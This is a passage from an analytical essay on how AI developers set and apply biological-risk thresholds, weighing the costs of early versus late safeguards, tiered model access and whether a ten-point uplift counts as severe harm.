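### Deciding before the evidence is complete

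In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, which include filters that block dangerous biology requests and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had been able to rule out that its earlier models crossed its threshold. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having shown that the model crossed it. OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High capability although it lacked definitive evidence that a novice could use it to cause severe harm, and it did the same with GPT-5 soon after.

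Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend entirely on the burden of proof. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear uplift but could not rule out a 2.6-fold one. That result puts the models below the threshold if a developer needs proof of uplift before it acts, but above it if the developer needs proof of safety.

Which standard is better depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Safeguards are worth having if

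probability that the model is dangerous × harm prevented > cost of the safeguards

Suppose a dangerous model would add $100 billion of expected harm a year, and safeguards would prevent half of it but cost legitimate users and the company $5 billion. The safeguards are worth their cost once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 10 percent, so the developer should act long before it has proof. But if attempts are thirty times rarer, as in the lowest of Righetti's best guesses, the safeguards prevent less than $2 billion of harm and aren't worth $5 billion even if the model is certainly dangerous. So the disagreement about how many people would attempt an attack also affects how much evidence a developer should wait for.

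Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the drawbacks of acting early unusually clearly. When the company released Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model, Opus 5, and expected this to frustrate people with harmless questions. In August it retrained the filter, which cut these diversions by about 85 percent and helped students, patients and doctors most. Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology and drug development because the company still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design.

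Anthropic considered holding the model back until its filters were more precise, but estimated that this would delay access for everyone by weeks or months. Using a broad filter instead put the burden on biologists and spared other users. That is defensible, since biologists could still use the weaker model and the company could loosen the filter later. It is harder to defend from the point of view of a patient whose treatment depends on the research that slowed down, and who will never know about the delay.

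If a developer acts too late and an epidemic follows, it would mostly harm people who had no part in the decision, many of whom had never used the model. The developer would face lawsuits and lose trust, but it could pay for only a small part of the damage. It bears much of the burden of early safeguards itself, through annoyed customers and higher computing bills. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, which followed a cyber incident, adds computing overhead of about 20 percent. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to act too late.

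Adding safeguards too late is also harder to correct than adding them too early. A company can narrow an overbroad filter within weeks, but it can't undo an attack or recall published weights. This favours early safeguards that expire unless new evidence supports them. Otherwise, "we can't rule it out" could justify restrictions indefinitely, because no affordable trial can exclude a small rise in an already low chance of success.

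### The newest models

By late 2026 all of Anthropic's most capable models are over the lower threshold. It is less certain whether they cross CB-2, though the company has judged three times since June that they don't. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" when it released Mythos 5 in June. In September it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 didn't cross CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a November commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reports that Mythos 5.2 didn't trigger CB-2 either, and agrees with the decision.

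The evidence Mowshowitz quotes shows why it is hard to set a threshold. Specialists had 16 hours to work on one of two research problems with Mythos 5.2, and 27 of the 32 said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still tended to overrate how original its ideas were. The estimate of time saved rose by almost 80 percent between the two models, which a rule based on time saved would have flagged but a rule based on feasible plans would not.

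Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to say what score would have crossed the threshold. He writes that "the frog continues to boil" and reasonably doubts that this kind of test would reveal a step change in advance. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also notes that the CB-2 decision depends heavily on tests that require a lot of expert labour, which a company can't easily repeat at full scale for every release.

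Anthropic responds to part of this uncertainty by releasing the same underlying model in two versions, as its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and security teams and life scientists must pass a verification programme to get it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, the company keeps records of their use for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

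A threshold describes what a model can do, but the harm also depends on who can use it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* represents this with a multiplier for each form of release:

expected harm = multiplier × expected harm with open access through a company's servers

The multiplier is 1 for open access, less than 1 for access limited to approved users, and possibly more than 1 for published weights, because users can remove the safeguards. By this reasoning, the split lets Anthropic keep the strongest biology help from the many people with little training, who account for most of the added risk in Righetti's model. Trained biologists get that help, but they need it least to carry out an attack and have so far hardly ever wanted to. The split therefore relies on the vetting and on professionals rarely wanting to attack in the future. It does little to stop an insider like the one the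 FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as High, and presented its biology tests as evidence that the model was below Critical. Its more recent tests focus on abilities that matter for the Critical threshold. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes separate tests in which the model predicts the results of unpublished experiments, invents new computational methods, and runs a simulated laboratory. Like Anthropic, OpenAI restricts some biology help to approved users, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards for its life-sciences model.

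In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold. It has since released the Gemini 4 models, and the earlier judgement doesn't apply to them.

### Testing a ten-point rise against "severe harm"

Righetti offers the kind of number that the developers' thresholds lack. In his main AI scenario, the share of science graduates able to make a virus rises by ten percentage points. He estimates that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, a harm he values at about $100 billion. He concludes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which he also puts at $100 billion.

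OpenAI's 2025 framework has a slightly different definition. Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Righetti's estimate clearly meets the first condition and falls just short of the second. Keeping his value for each death but using other assumptions discussed earlier changes the result.

| Assumption | Extra expected deaths a year | Value | Thousands of deaths? | Hundreds of billions of dollars? |
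|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's headline estimate | 12,000 | $100 billion | Yes | Just short |
| AI does not increase attempts | about 6,000 | $50 billion | Yes | No |
| Averages instead of medians | about 50,000 | $400 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Attempts thirty times rarer | 400 | $3 billion | No | No |

His conclusion holds in three of the four cases, at least when measured by deaths, but fails if attempts are as rare as his appendix suggests. It also assumes that OpenAI's definition refers to expected harm per year. OpenAI may instead have meant the harm from a single event. Any epidemic would then qualify, however unlikely, and the definition would not help decide how much uplift is too much.

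The ten-point threshold needs a fixed baseline, since ten releases that each add one point would cause the same harm as one release that adds ten. It may also be too high. If deaths rise roughly in proportion to uplift, a rise of less than two points would add 2,000 expected deaths a year, which is enough to count as thousands. A trial would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2.7 percent, but only about 85 for a rise from 1 to 11 percent, which is close to the size of the trial by Hong and colleagues. A developer could be tempted to choose ten points because an affordable trial can detect a rise that large, but on Righetti's figures it would then tolerate up to 12,000 expected deaths a year before it had to act.
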